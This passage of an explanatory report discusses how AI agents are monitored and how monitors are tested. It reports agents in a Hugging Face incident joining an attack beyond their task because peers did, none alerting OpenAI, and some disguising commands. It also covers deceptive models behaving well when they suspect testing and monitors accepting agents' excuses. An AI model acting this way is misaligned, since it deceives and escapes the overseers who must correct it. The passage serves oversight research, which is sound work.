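The agents in the Hugging Face incident influenced one another too. Some reasoned that the attack was outside their task but that they should continue because their peers were doing it. They sometimes restrained each other. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* describes an agent that dropped a plan to contact a real person after another agent vetoed it. But peer k-oversight offers little protection in a group like this one, where only a handful of the 1,200 agents considered alerting OpenAI and none did.

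The agents weren't a random sample, which weakens this evidence against peer reporting. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the message board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. An honest agent working elsewhere might have reported the board if it had known about it.

A detection rate measured on separate runs also doesn't show whether a monitor's failures are connected, which matters when many agents act together. Suppose 700 agents join the same attack, and a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, the monitor is almost certain to catch at least one, which may be enough to expose the attack. But if all 700 rely on a justification that the monitor accepts, as METR's analysts accepted approval from "the board", it may miss every one.

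A monitor that oversees a group of agents needs to combine evidence from several runs, for instance by checking whether agents that should be isolated are using the same unusual names or files. It may also need evidence its owner can't get. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, warn that interactions between agents from different organisations can cause failures that are beyond any single organisation's controls.

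### Testing coverage and detection

monika_j and Hobbhahn, writing for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, propose six claims about monitoring inside an AI company. They start with coverage, that monitors operate wherever the company uses agents internally. Another claim is that the monitors would detect an agent running outside the company's control, and another is that the monitors are themselves trusted. The purpose is to establish whether anyone would notice an agent subverting its monitor, and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. Under the approach that Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out, the developer makes safety claims and independent evaluators try to verify or disprove them.

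Coverage is the place to start, since an excellent monitor can't find anything in runs it never reads. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that less than 0.1% of OpenAI's internal traffic was outside its monitoring, mostly in custom or local set-ups. That is a small share, but it could be an unusually risky one, because unusual experiments tend to need custom set-ups. The tests behind the Hugging Face incident were also unmonitored. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* therefore recommends that companies report coverage separately for each type of deployment. (GovAI is a research institute, and offline monitoring means reading runs after they happen.)

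A developer testing a monitor first has to decide what it should detect. AISI's primer names mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies. A test set needs examples of all of these, including harm that builds up over several permitted steps.

Checking a random sample of real runs is a poor way to learn what a monitor misses. In the earlier example, the single monitor leaves 97,535 runs unflagged, only 25 of which are bad. A person who read 1,000 of these at random would find no bad runs about three times in four. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

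Planted faults, like those in Rahman's secret tests, solve this problem because the developer knows where they are. The number needed depends on how low a miss rate the developer wants to establish. If a monitor catches all of 60 planted faults, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of faults of that kind. Showing that it misses fewer than 1% takes about 300 planted faults with no misses.

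After a monitor flags a fault, human reviewers still have to recognize it as a problem. GovAI recommends reporting three numbers: the share of planted attacks that the system sends to human reviewers, the share of those that the reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. If the system sends 90% of attacks to reviewers and they escalate 70% of those, the company acts on only 63% of the attacks. Even a high escalation rate can be useless if detection is slow, since an agent might finish an attack hours before anyone reads about it.

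### When a test looks like a test

GovAI warns that planted attacks are informative only if they resemble real ones. Realism is hard to achieve with capable models, which often suspect that they are being tested. Apollo Research points out that a model that can deceive and knows it is being evaluated could appear harmless during the test and behave differently afterwards.

A monitoring test can become less reliable if either the agent or the monitor suspects it is being tested. An agent may behave well when it recognises an artificial opportunity to cheat, which leaves the developer with few realistic examples of cheating to show the monitor. If a monitor recognises a planted fault, it may be more careful than usual, as some assessors were in the peer-preservation experiments, and the test will then underestimate its usual miss rate.

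Anthropic measured how realistic its automated tests of coding agents were by having a language model judge compare each test transcript with a real one and choose the more realistic. If the judge couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test about half the time. It chose the test in 4.6% of comparisons at first, and in 32.8% after Anthropic gave its testing agent access to real instructions, tool definitions and codebases. The judge could still often tell the difference, so a model under test might be able to as well.

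A developer testing a monitor can avoid much of the problem by taking a genuine run and changing a single step, so that everything around the fault is real. OpenAI tests its monitors partly on recorded incidents, which are realistic throughout. But well-known incidents may lose their value as tests, because descriptions of them can end up in training data. Anderson expects this to happen with the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research also wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's internal state, where they may find signs of suspicion that the model doesn't write down.

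### Trust and disclosure

A monitor can have a low average miss rate and still be untrustworthy with particular agents. METR's doubts about its analysts suggest two tests. A developer can show the monitor the same planted faults in runs by its own model and by others, and compare the miss rates. The developer can also test whether the monitor adopts the agent's point of view by keeping the agent's actions the same but adding a plausible excuse, such as a claim that other agents had approved them. A trustworthy monitor should flag both versions about equally often, unless the excuse is a genuine authorisation.

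These tests can find a monitor that is biased or easy to persuade. They are less useful against one that deliberately ignores only the most important attacks, because it could pass every ordinary test. This is a good reason to keep some checks that don't depend on the monitor, such as METR's attempt to trace messages back to the actions that produced them.

Testing disclosure partly means testing the company. Evaluators can plant a serious incident and follow the report to see who receives it, how long that takes and whether anyone has the authority to stop the agents. It is harder to test whether the public would hear about a real incident. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's account, although METR states that no important information is missing except where it says so. METR also acknowledges that, when drafting the account, it took into account the risk of discouraging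 companies from inviting outside investigators in future.

Companies have begun to give outsiders more regular access. In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff members will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI has agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which matters because a report of no problems means little if readers don't know what the evaluators could see. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments that include the monitoring of internal agents, with detailed public reports at least every three months.

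### Replacing judgement with formal checks

Some rules are precise enough to check without judgement. FormalJudge, a system by Zhou and colleagues, uses a language model to break a request into simple facts and rules. A program called a solver then checks whether the facts satisfy the rules.

In one example, a user asks for a trip to Paris on a budget of $800 and says that if the trip involves a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a $450 flight that lands on 16 March and a $300 hotel from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the hotel starts a day too early, so the solver rejects the booking. A language-model judge might overlook the one-day difference.

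Across three benchmarks and seven agent models, FormalJudge improved on ordinary language-model judges by an average of 16.6%. Even a 7-billion-parameter judge using the method was more than 90% accurate at detecting deception by a model ten times its size. With feedback from FormalJudge, agents' accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds of revision.

However, the solver's proof covers only the final step. If the language model gets a fact or a rule wrong, the solver will give a definite answer to the wrong question. In the Paris example, the user wants the hotel to start on the arrival day, but the formal rule wrongly also allows later dates, so a hotel booked from 20 March would pass. Even if the language model gets each fact right 98% of the time, a check that depends on ten facts will have all ten right only about 82% of the time.

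Zhou and colleagues argue that an agent can't persuade the solver to give a favourable verdict, because the system ignores the agent's explanations and uses only its actions and their results. This is an advantage over METR's analysts, which accepted the agents' excuses. But the system depends on a genuine record of the agent's actions, and agents in the July incident had learned to disguise some of their commands.

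The 16.6% figure also depends on AI judgement. Zhou and colleagues had no human labels for the runs, so they used the majority verdict of three models, which each assessed every run three times. One of the three, Claude Opus 4.5, was also the judge in the main comparison. The gain therefore measures agreement with models that may share each other's mistakes.

Formal checks are still best for spending limits, lists of files an agent may change, and rules about dates, where software can read the facts directly from structured data. They are much less useful for detecting whether an agent is misleading its user, because nobody can write a complete rule for that.

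### Whether people can remain the overseers

Hall and Thompson think AI oversight of AI is unavoidable because agents produce far more text than people can read, and METR's experience supports this. Reid and colleagues list as a risk of multi-agent systems that oversight can become overloaded before people can intervene. Having a person approve each action would also slow agents down so much that a company might stop asking for approval.

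Albergotti accepts that AI monitoring is the fallback but argues that it currently falls short, and that better tools may need investment on a scale only governments can provide. On this view, people's inability to keep up makes effective AI monitors desirable but doesn't show that the monitors work.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues instead for rebuilding the work around human overseers. One argument for this is that a company controls the volume of work, since it decides how many agents to run, how long they work before stopping and how much they change at once. If no person can understand a week of an agent's work, the company could have the agent stop every hour and present a small change with the evidence needed to check it.

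Adding a human reviewer at the end of the existing process is unlikely to be enough. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) studied 36 people overseeing AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

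Supporters of AI monitors can cite this as evidence that people aren't a safe alternative. But it also supports redesigning the participants' task, since they were making an effort and had no way to tell that their checks were insufficient. *Looks Fine to Me* recommends helping people recognise when their evidence can't support the conclusion they are about to draw. For example, a coding tool could warn reviewers when none of the tests they ran covers the code the agent changed.

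Redesign is most practical for small numbers of decisions where mistakes would be serious, such as changes to a payment system or to the monitors themselves. It would be very burdensome for routine work. It also can't help with an investigation like METR's, in which the agents had produced the 1,300 transcripts before any person began to read them.
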